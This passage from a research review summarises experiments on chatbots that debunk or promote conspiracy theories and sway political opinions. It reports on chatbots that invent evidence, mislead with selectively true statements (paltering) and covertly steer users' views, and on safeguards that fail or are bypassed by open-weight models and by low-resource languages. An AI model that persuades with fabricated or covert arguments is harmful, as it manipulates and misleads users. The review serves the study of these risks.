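| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The chatbot had to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The chatbot had to be as brief as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected to debate the chatbot | 131 | 11.9 |
| Announced aim | Participants knew that it would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
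| Summary without evidence | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants gave the first rating before explaining their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second study** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
| Single message | The chatbot wrote one message and the exchange ended | 364 | 11.8 |
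| Unrelated chat | Participants discussed pets, firefighters or medical care | 203 | 1.4 |

Only barring the chatbot from using evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Ratings still fell by 3.8 points, but this may overstate what the chatbot achieved without facts, because ratings in the second study fell by 1.4 points even when nobody discussed the theory.

In most versions the chatbot made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation, but under the ban it averaged fewer than one. Instead, it said that it disagreed, acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, and told stories about false beliefs. In 91% of these conversations, its first message also asked participants to think about the people affected by the events. For example, someone who doubts that fire could have brought down the World Trade Center might normally read how hot the steel became, but under the ban would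 more likely read an appeal to consider the victims and the firefighters.

The other versions may still have changed the effect somewhat. Each comparison in the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. For example, the results are compatible with announcing the aim reducing the effect by 6 points or increasing it by about 2. However, the researchers can be confident that each of these versions kept at least half of the baseline effect.

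### Trust in machines

The effect doesn't seem to depend on participants seeing the chatbot as objective. Some people think computers are more objective than humans, and the standard instructions encourage this by describing the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". But when participants were told that the chatbot would try to change their minds, the effect fell by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance.

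Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Beliefs fell by comparable amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This shows that the source need not be a machine, but people presumably respect experts too, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would have accepted the same claims from someone whose judgment they didn't respect.

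People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs somewhat more. *Just the Facts* combined its second study with both experiments from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7. Each additional point of trust went with an extra 2.1 points of belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below the average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than the control group.

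### Rapport

The first study also gives some evidence that the chatbot's effect does not depend on warmth. A language model rated the chatbot's first messages for rapport, meaning how much they validated the participant and looked for common ground. Rapport was 1.4 SD lower than in the baseline version when the chatbot was told only to inform, and 1.1 SD lower when it was told to be brief. Beliefs fell at least as much in both versions as in the baseline. When the chatbot was not allowed to use facts, it was as friendly as in the baseline version but reduced belief much less.

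Across these conversations, beliefs also changed more when messages contained more facts and reasoning, by 4.9 points per standard deviation. Citing more sources and experts was associated with an extra 3.2 points, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. These correlations could arise partly because some theories are easier to refute. A chatbot can cite many facts against the claim that the moon landing was staged, but fewer against a vague claim that powerful people hide things.

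When participants who became less sure of the conspiracy theory explained why, they mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed what they had said. Their explanations agree with the experiment's results, but are weaker evidence because people don't always know what changed their minds.

However, the ban on facts removed evidence, sources and reasoning all at once, so we can't tell which matters most. It may also have made the chatbot irritating. If the man who asked about the flag had read only about the astronauts' courage, he might have thought the chatbot was dodging his question. Some of the lost effect could come from annoyance rather than the missing facts.

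A fairer comparison might have the chatbot use facts and also appeal to what each person cares about. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested a similar approach with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One chatbot tailored its arguments to the participant's information and another to their values, and both checked the facts. Both reduced belief in the claims compared with an unrelated conversation, and their effects did not differ significantly.

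Rapport added little in these experiments, but the chatbot had only a few minutes to build any. The results show that facts can change a belief without an emotional bond, though they leave open how much such a bond could influence beliefs.

### Dialogue and measurement

A single message written for one participant had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to slightly over 100%. The chance to raise objections and hear answers may therefore help a little, but most of the effect comes from the chatbot's first answer to the person's reasons. A concise chatbot also worked, using about half as many words as the baseline one and making about a third fewer claims.

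The single message makes it easier to see how a human could do the same. An expert on the moon landings could write an equally good reply to the man who asked about the flag, but would struggle if other people asked about vaccines or the Kennedy assassination. If *Just the Facts* is right, the chatbot's main advantage is that it can answer questions on so many subjects.

The way the researchers measured belief could also have exaggerated the effect. Suppose the man rates the sentence "The government staged the moon landings, as the waving flag shows". He might lower his rating because he now accepts that the flag proves nothing, even if he still believes the landings were staged. To test this, the researchers had the model leave the participant's evidence out of the sentence. Belief still fell by 13.3 points, so people had become less confident in the theory itself.

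Explaining a belief at length might also change how people rate it, so the researchers took the first rating before participants had described their evidence in detail. The result again barely changed. Comparison with the unrelated chat controls for the tendency of extreme ratings to become milder.

It is harder to rule out that participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If they did, announcing the chatbot's aim should have increased the effect, because participants then knew which answer that was. The effect was slightly smaller instead. It also seems unlikely that people would keep pretending for two months.

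### What this means for motivated reasoning

The conversations also weakened belief among people who considered their theory very important, which is hard to reconcile with the view that believers reject evidence because they need their theory to be true. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group among participants who called their theory very important to how they understood the world, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else. The difference could be chance. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, the effect was still 7.3 points. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, likewise found that the method worked on theories that have fed prejudice against Jews for centuries.

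In the 2024 study, the chatbot conversations reduced belief less among people who attached more importance to their theory, and by only 5.8 points among those who gave it the highest importance. Belief also fell less among people who had previously heard counterarguments and found them weak. Needs for safety or belonging may still help explain why someone takes up a theory, even if they don't prevent evidence from weakening their belief later.

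### Theories about events that are still unfolding

Critics of old conspiracy theories have had decades to collect evidence against them, but in the days after a shooting there may be almost none. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested the method under these conditions in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (August 2026).

Their first experiment started three days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The gunman had left no manifesto, and investigators did not know his motive. The second experiment took place about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when more was known about the suspect. The two samples included 472 and 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy.

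Because the language models had finished their training before these events, the researchers wrote the known facts into the chatbot's instructions, along with rumours that journalists or police had disproved and questions that were still open. Half the participants discussed their suspicions with this chatbot for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, and the rest debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

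Belief fell by 7.0 points more in the conversation about Trump than in the chat about pets, and by 7.5 points more in the conversation about Kirk. The list of facts reduced belief by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets, so giving people accurate information was not enough. This fits the results for the single message, which worked well because it dealt with the reader's own reasons. But the list differed from the conversation in other ways, including how much attention it required, so the comparison can't show that tailoring alone made the difference.

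The chatbot had little evidence to draw on about the Trump shooting, and it used facts and logic in a smaller share of its sentences than in conversations about older theories. In a larger share, it stressed how much was still unknown, recommended reliable sources or asked what would count as evidence. It had more evidence in the conversations about Kirk, and its methods there were close to the usual ones.

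The chatbot's success with few facts does not necessarily contradict *Just the Facts*. Pointing out that an unexplained motive is not evidence of a plot is still a reasoned argument, and the ban in *Just the Facts* would have excluded it. The believers also had little evidence of their own, and their opinions were only days old. The effect was about half as large as for established theories in the second study of *Just the Facts*. This is what one would expect if evidence matters, although the models and participants also differed. The chatbot's strategies were not assigned at random, so it is unclear which of them worked.

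Chatbots can also get breaking news badly wrong. In 34 conversations, the chatbot falsely claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions described his death.

The evidence that debunking one conspiracy theory protects people against the next is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their answers. Participants who had discussed Kirk's death did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer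 statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

### Who takes part and how far they move

The participants in *Just the Facts* were paid volunteers from an online survey platform. Of the 3,988 people who started the first study, 1,828 were excluded because they described no conspiracy theory, and hundreds more because they failed attention checks or dropped out early, leaving 1,290. Excluding people with no theory is reasonable, since they have nothing to give up. The other exclusions favour people who read carefully and write clear answers, and written arguments may affect these people most. Participants were also more educated than the American public and less often Christian. In 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with less attentive volunteers from another company, and the effect was still 11 points.

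Most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. In *Just the Facts*, 16.5% of people who started above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the baseline conversation in the first study, and 23.1% did in the second, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. Some people changed their minds almost completely and others hardly at all, so the standard deviation of ratings in the first study rose from 15.6 points before the baseline conversation to 24.6 after it.

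It is also unclear whether these changes affect behaviour. The 2024 study found changes in what people said they intended to do, but it did not observe their behaviour. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation did not reduce support for political violence, but that support was already very low.

Another problem is that the standard instruction tells the chatbot to argue against whatever theory a participant names without first checking whether it is true, and some conspiracies are real. The procedure can also increase belief in conspiracies, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. A one-sided instruction seems unnecessary, at least for debunking, because the chatbot that only had to describe the evidence, and could say which of a participant's claims were true, reduced belief by about as much as the one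 that had to persuade.

Finally, the most committed believers might never start such a conversation. Volunteers for *Just the Facts* did not know the subject when they signed up, and only about 3% left after the conversation began. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the conversation about the shooting, compared with 3 who quit the chat about pets, although twice as many people had been assigned to the first. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts did not inflate the result. But everyone who stayed was paid to finish a survey. Outside a study, believers would have to open the chatbot themselves and ask it whether they were wrong, and none of these experiments measured how many would.

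## Chatbot conversations that strengthen conspiracy beliefs

If chatbots weaken conspiracy beliefs mainly by giving facts that address a person's reasons for believing, invented facts might strengthen those beliefs just as well. Few people can check during a conversation how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became, so a false temperature may convince them as easily as the real one. But false theories usually have less evidence, and if people weigh arguments as carefully as Mercier thinks, a chatbot should have less success arguing for a false theory than against it.

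*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Most of the detailed figures here come from an earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which covers the first three experiments.

### Why the participants had to be unsure

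The debunking experiments recruited believers, who would have been a poor choice for comparing debunking with promotion. If someone rates their belief in a theory at 80 out of 100, that rating can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20. The researchers could have tested debunking on believers and promotion on sceptics, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and those differences might have explained any gap between the two effects.

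The researchers therefore asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give reasons on both sides. A language model screened the answers, and anyone who sounded convinced either way had one chance to try again. Participants then rated the theory, and the analysis included only those whose initial rating was between 25 and 75.

The survey software randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The conversations resembled those in the debunking experiments, but participants could send between two and ten messages.

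### Equal effects in both directions

In Study 1, the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Participants started at about 55 on average, so promotion typically moved them from unsure to leaning towards belief.

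Study 2 used the same instructions with the standard GPT-4o, which had OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

| Study | Model | People | Change after promotion | Change after debunking | Average accuracy of claims (promoting / debunking) |
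|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.55 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

These three experiments had no control group that chatted about something unrelated. Because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in Study 1 is solid evidence that the conversations changed people's ratings. It is less certain that promotion and debunking had equally large effects. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, promotion added about 16 points and debunking removed about 10.

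The results also varied between theories. In Study 1, promotion raised belief by 20.5 points for theories about COVID-19 and by 13.8 points for theories about the Kennedy assassination. Debunking lowered belief by 26 points for the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, but only 43 people discussed it. For theories about rigged American elections, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points, while the effect of debunking was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

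One participant in Study 1 was unsure whether the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals that aircraft supposedly release into the sky, and rated the theory at 49. The chatbot endorsed the theory in its first message. It mentioned "classified documents" and independent laboratories that had supposedly found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. Later it described damage to people's health and echoed the participant's outrage. The participant replied tentatively at first, but by the end wrote that everyone needed to stand up and demand that the spraying stop. Their rating rose to 99, then fell to 10 after a second chatbot corrected the false claims.

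### Differences behind the averages

Few people moved as far as that participant. In Study 1, only 8% of those who talked to the promoting chatbot shifted 40 points or more toward its position, compared with 16% for the debunking chatbot. Promotion more often produced small changes. The researchers suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to give up their belief more completely.

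They also raise the possibility that truth has an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But the scale may explain part of the difference. A rise of 40 points is possible only from 60 or below, and a fall of 40 only from 40 or above. Participants started at about 55 on average, so more of them had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

Participants preferred the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories. In Study 1 they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information (6.2 compared with 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a scale from 1 to 7 after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking.

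This is understandable, since participants had picked theories they half believed. One chatbot told them their suspicions were right, while the other challenged those suspicions. They had probably also heard the official account before, so arguments for the theory were more likely to be new to them. But the result means that a company could not rely on users' ratings to find out that its chatbot was misleading them.

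The effects also spread slightly to theories not discussed in the conversations. Scores on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs scale rose after the chatbot promoted a theory and fell after it debunked one. Debunking was less effective, relative to promotion, for people who scored high on that scale at the start. Participants' initial trust in AI made no consistent difference, although in *Just the Facts* people with more trust changed their beliefs somewhat more.

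### Correcting the new beliefs

The researchers could not ethically leave people with false beliefs that the experiment had encouraged. Everyone who had talked to the promoting chatbot therefore read that it might have given them false information, and answered questions to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail.

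In Study 1 this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 2 belief fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. So people did not keep their new beliefs when they learned that the evidence was false.

But people who had only talked to the debunking chatbot ended about 12 points below where they started, roughly twice the net drop of those in Study 1 who were first misled and then corrected. The misled group may still have believed some of the false case, though the correcting chatbot also had a narrower task, since it focused on the false claims from the first conversation rather than the whole theory.

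The conditions for correction were also unusually favourable. Within minutes, the researchers who had arranged the deception told participants about it and rebutted each false claim. Participants could then easily guess which way their ratings were supposed to move. People deceived by a chatbot at home get no such notice. If they come across a rebuttal months later, it will probably address the theory in general, and by then they may have repeated the claims to friends. Because the researchers corrected participants straight away, the experiments could not show how well a delayed correction would work or how long the new beliefs would have lasted without one. In the 2024 study, the effect of debunking lasted at least two months.

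Outside a study, people would usually have to look for a correction themselves, and a friendly chatbot may give them less reason to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of fact-checks by chatbots so far as mixed, and cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

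David Rand, who worked on both the debunking and the promotion experiments, has helped build chatbots that check posts on the social network Bluesky when a user tags them. In an interview in To Vima, he points out that other people who open the comments may also see the correction. This is an advantage over correcting one person at a time, but it doesn't help in private conversations, where there are no onlookers to request a fact-check.

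### The truth constraint

Study 3 tested a simple remedy, an instruction to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments, even if the conspiracy in question had never happened. The researchers again used the standard GPT-4o and gave this instruction to both the promoting and the debunking chatbot.

To check whether the chatbots followed their instructions, the researchers had one language model split the chatbots' messages into factual claims. A second model, connected to a search engine, looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The second model checked 95,705 claims across the three studies, about 40 per conversation.

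In Study 1, 19.7% of the promoting chatbot's claims scored below 40, as did 10.0% of the debunking chatbot's. So even the debunking chatbot sometimes used false evidence to argue for the right conclusion. Scores this low became much rarer in both groups under the truth constraint. The average score for promoting claims rose from 77 in Study 2 to 90, nearly the same as for debunking claims. The researchers conclude that the model could have avoided many of its earlier falsehoods.

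The constraint reduced the effect of promotion to 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.2 points. Arguing for a false theory was now less effective than arguing against it, as one would expect if people weigh evidence and the evidence is real.

Part of the reduction in belief came from conversations in which the chatbot did not promote the theory as instructed. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the first message made no real attempt to argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 such conversations and found that the chatbot often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, about as much as after deliberate debunking.

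These failures lower the group's average. If belief fell by 14.4 points in 15% of conversations and still rose by 4.55 overall, it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%, which is two-thirds of the effect in Study 2. The earlier version of the paper calls this a 67% reduction, but 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained. By this calculation, about half of the truth constraint's benefit came from conversations in which the chatbot did not really promote the theory, and the rest came from weaker persuasion when it did.

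For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked only at theories that the model would argue both for and against. Promotion was still weaker than debunking for these theories, but only by 3.2 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to 6 points.

### How accurate claims can still mislead

A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out other relevant facts. Psychologists call this paltering. For example, a chatbot could cite the congressional committee that suspected a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy, but leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, which a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected as evidence in 1982.

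Paltering seems to have been common even without the constraint, since most of the promoting chatbot's claims were accurate in all three studies. In the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because accuracy was not randomly assigned. Some theories have more true material in their favour and may be easier to promote with accurate claims.

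Some increases in belief may have been reasonable, because participants chose the theories themselves and some theories have real evidence behind them. A person who learns a relevant fact and moves from 50 to 55 may be responding sensibly. The experiments measured how far people moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

The accuracy scores also have limits. A language model assigned them, and it may be unreliable on obscure subjects, where a search finds little or turns up mostly sources that repeat the rumour. The researchers chose this method because earlier work had found that it agreed well with human fact-checkers. But even a perfect checker would miss paltering if it examined claims one at a time, because each claim would be true.

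Telling a model to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be. Nature Asia describes experiments on voters in which models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", as Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai put it in a commentary on the study. Anyone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can also leave the instruction out. Costello and colleagues therefore present the constraint as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse.

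### Models that refuse

A safeguard against deliberate misuse would have to come from the model itself. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models try to persuade when told to, whether or not they succeed. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who disbelieved it, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade. The statements included 100 conspiracy theories, and leading models readily argued for them. Costello and colleagues later used the same judge to count failed attempts in their own experiments. The judge agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

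Study 4 switched from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, to newer models. One of them, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. OpenAI's safeguards had therefore become far more effective since Study 2, when they had almost no effect.

Other models of about the same age were less strict. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time when told to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Earlier models had almost never refused. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the most extreme topics, such as radicalisation, so their developers seem to have treated conspiracy theories as less dangerous. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may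 reflect a change in the model, but the tests also differed, since only one used simulated users and a fixed list of statements.

A model that refused to argue for any conspiracy theory might also refuse to argue that real conspiracies, such as the Tuskegee study, took place. Requiring the model only to be truthful would avoid this problem.

People who want to promote a theory can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor the conversations. In a small replication from January 2026, Begmuratov gave four such models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models argued for the statements 85–100% of the time. The safety training of small models was also less effective in Uzbek, a language with relatively little text in their training data.

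## Political persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Models that refuse to promote conspiracy theories may still argue for a policy. In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), four leading models argued for their assigned side on immigration or the minimum wage in every conversation. Whether a country should raise its minimum wage also depends partly on what a person values, while whether the moon landings happened is purely a question of fact. Facts might therefore matter less in changing political opinions than in changing conspiracy beliefs, and a sympathetic manner might matter more.

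### The Levers experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The experiments used 19 language models and covered 707 policy issues in areas such as healthcare, housing, immigration and tax, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions.

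Each participant rated three statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Opinions moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on average, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it at the start. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, whereas the effect of debunking conspiracy theories in the 2024 study had barely faded after two months.

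The researchers then varied the features that people most often expect to make AI persuasive, which they call levers.

| Lever | Comparison | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | Open models with and without it | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing the most promising reply | Open models with and without it | 2.3 |
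| Choosing the most promising reply | Commercial models with and without it | 0.6 |
| Prompting | Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Chatbot with and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but clearly so only among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, size made no reliable difference. The newer of two GPT-4o versions moved opinions by 11.8 points and the older by 8.6, though they were about the same size. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. So the way a company trains a model can affect its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in size.

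The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which barely helped. In the other, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and run it outside any company's control.

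### Why personal information added little

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added no more than 1 point to their effect in any version the researchers tested. They gave some models the participant's first rating and explanation, and trained others with details such as age, gender, education and party.

The personalisation tests measured only the value of giving a chatbot extra information about a person. A chatbot without that information can still respond to what the person types. If a retired nurse objects that a policy would hurt hospitals, it can talk about hospitals without knowing her age or party beforehand. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the debunking experiments, where answering a person's own reasons appeared to matter.

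GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A message therefore had about two thirds of a conversation's effect, not far below the 79% that Costello and colleagues estimated for conspiracy theories.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Some were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or mention that similar people supported the policy. Another was to use deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about a person's views and listen at length before they argue. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive.

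To find out why, the researchers measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. A statement that nurses' pay has fallen since 2010 would count, but not one that nurses deserve better. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at .87.

Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all the conditions the researchers varied, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

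One explanation is that people learn new reasons to support a policy and respond sensibly to them. Another is that a stream of figures makes the chatbot seem knowledgeable, whether or not the figures are right. A participant who reads 25 claims in nine minutes has about 20 seconds for each, too little to check them. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence also changes a chatbot's tone and message length. With only eight instructions, the correlation between density and persuasion was also very uncertain, estimated at .76 but plausibly anywhere from .05 to .99.

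Information plays a larger role when chatbots are compared with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes contests between chatbots and elite debaters or professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers in one of these studies had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that the chatbots moved opinions about 5 points further than the experts did. Their advantage came from delivering more information quickly. When the researchers limited the chatbot to human speed and length and coached the experts, the two did equally well.

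### Newer models complicate the explanation

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments, from August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants and measured how many people supported a policy after the conversation. Compared with a control group, GPT-5 moved 20% of participants to its side with the basic instruction but only 11% with the information instruction. GPT-4.1, an earlier model, also persuaded fewer people with the information instruction. Claude and Grok persuaded slightly more, but those gains were small enough to be due to chance.

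The researchers also had a model rate how much each conversation relied on each of ten strategies. Use of sources, evidence and numbers had no clear association with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had the strongest association. GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the basic instruction. But urging action may not be what changed people's opinions, since a chatbot may do it only after the person has begun to agree.

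So the link between information and persuasion depends on the model. Newer models may already use as many facts as are useful when given a basic instruction, so asking for more only crowds out other effective techniques. Chen and colleagues also object to experiments that ban facts, because a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. The same objection applies to the ban in the debunking experiments, although participants there also credited evidence in their own explanations.

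Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots could persuade people to sign petitions, but the strategies that changed behaviour differed from those that changed attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that conversations full of information were less effective at prompting action.

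### More persuasive and less accurate

Most claims in the Levers experiments were accurate. A model with access to web search rated 81% of them above 50 on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and its ratings agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers. However, the settings that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

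The researchers tested whether falsehoods persuade better than facts or are a by-product of making many claims. They told a large Llama model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. This test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, among chatbots that made the same total number of claims, those that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive.

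The false claims therefore seem more likely to be a by-product of supplying so much evidence. Any subject has a limited number of well-established facts that favour one side, and a chatbot that must keep producing evidence may start to stretch or invent it. This fits the experiments in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories, where false evidence worked about as well as true evidence. A chatbot that needs a lot of evidence can include false claims without becoming much less persuasive if its audience cannot tell the difference.

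The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective settings. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points. In these conversations, the chatbots made 22 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

### A field experiment with a covert persuader

All these participants had agreed to discuss politics in a paid survey. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) suggests that people may be much harder to influence outside such surveys. Tadepalli argues that influence outside surveys has not appeared at all, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. That argument has limited force, because someone who changes their vote after talking to a chatbot leaves no public trace.

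*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured the effect more directly between June and October 2026. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and persuaded thousands of people to use it. Kalla had previously worked on the review of 49 election experiments in which campaigning had no measurable effect on general-election votes. The researchers feared that a company could secretly instruct a popular chatbot to influence its users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people were asking about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could easily notice this, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

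The platform offered web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data, and their trust in it rose slightly.

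The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone without conditions.
- Another 1,106 people continued with the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also continued with the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

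The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. The covert chatbot could raise it only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. For example, a woman who opposed basic income might ask for help with a budget after losing her job. The chatbot would help with the budget, then mention that some people propose a guaranteed monthly payment and that it would give workers time to find a suitable job. Participants chose what to talk about and received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

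After eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income on scales from 1 to 5. Covert persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In the original units, these effects are 0.05 and 0.49. A scale from 1 to 5 covers four steps, so each step equals 25 points on a 100-point scale:

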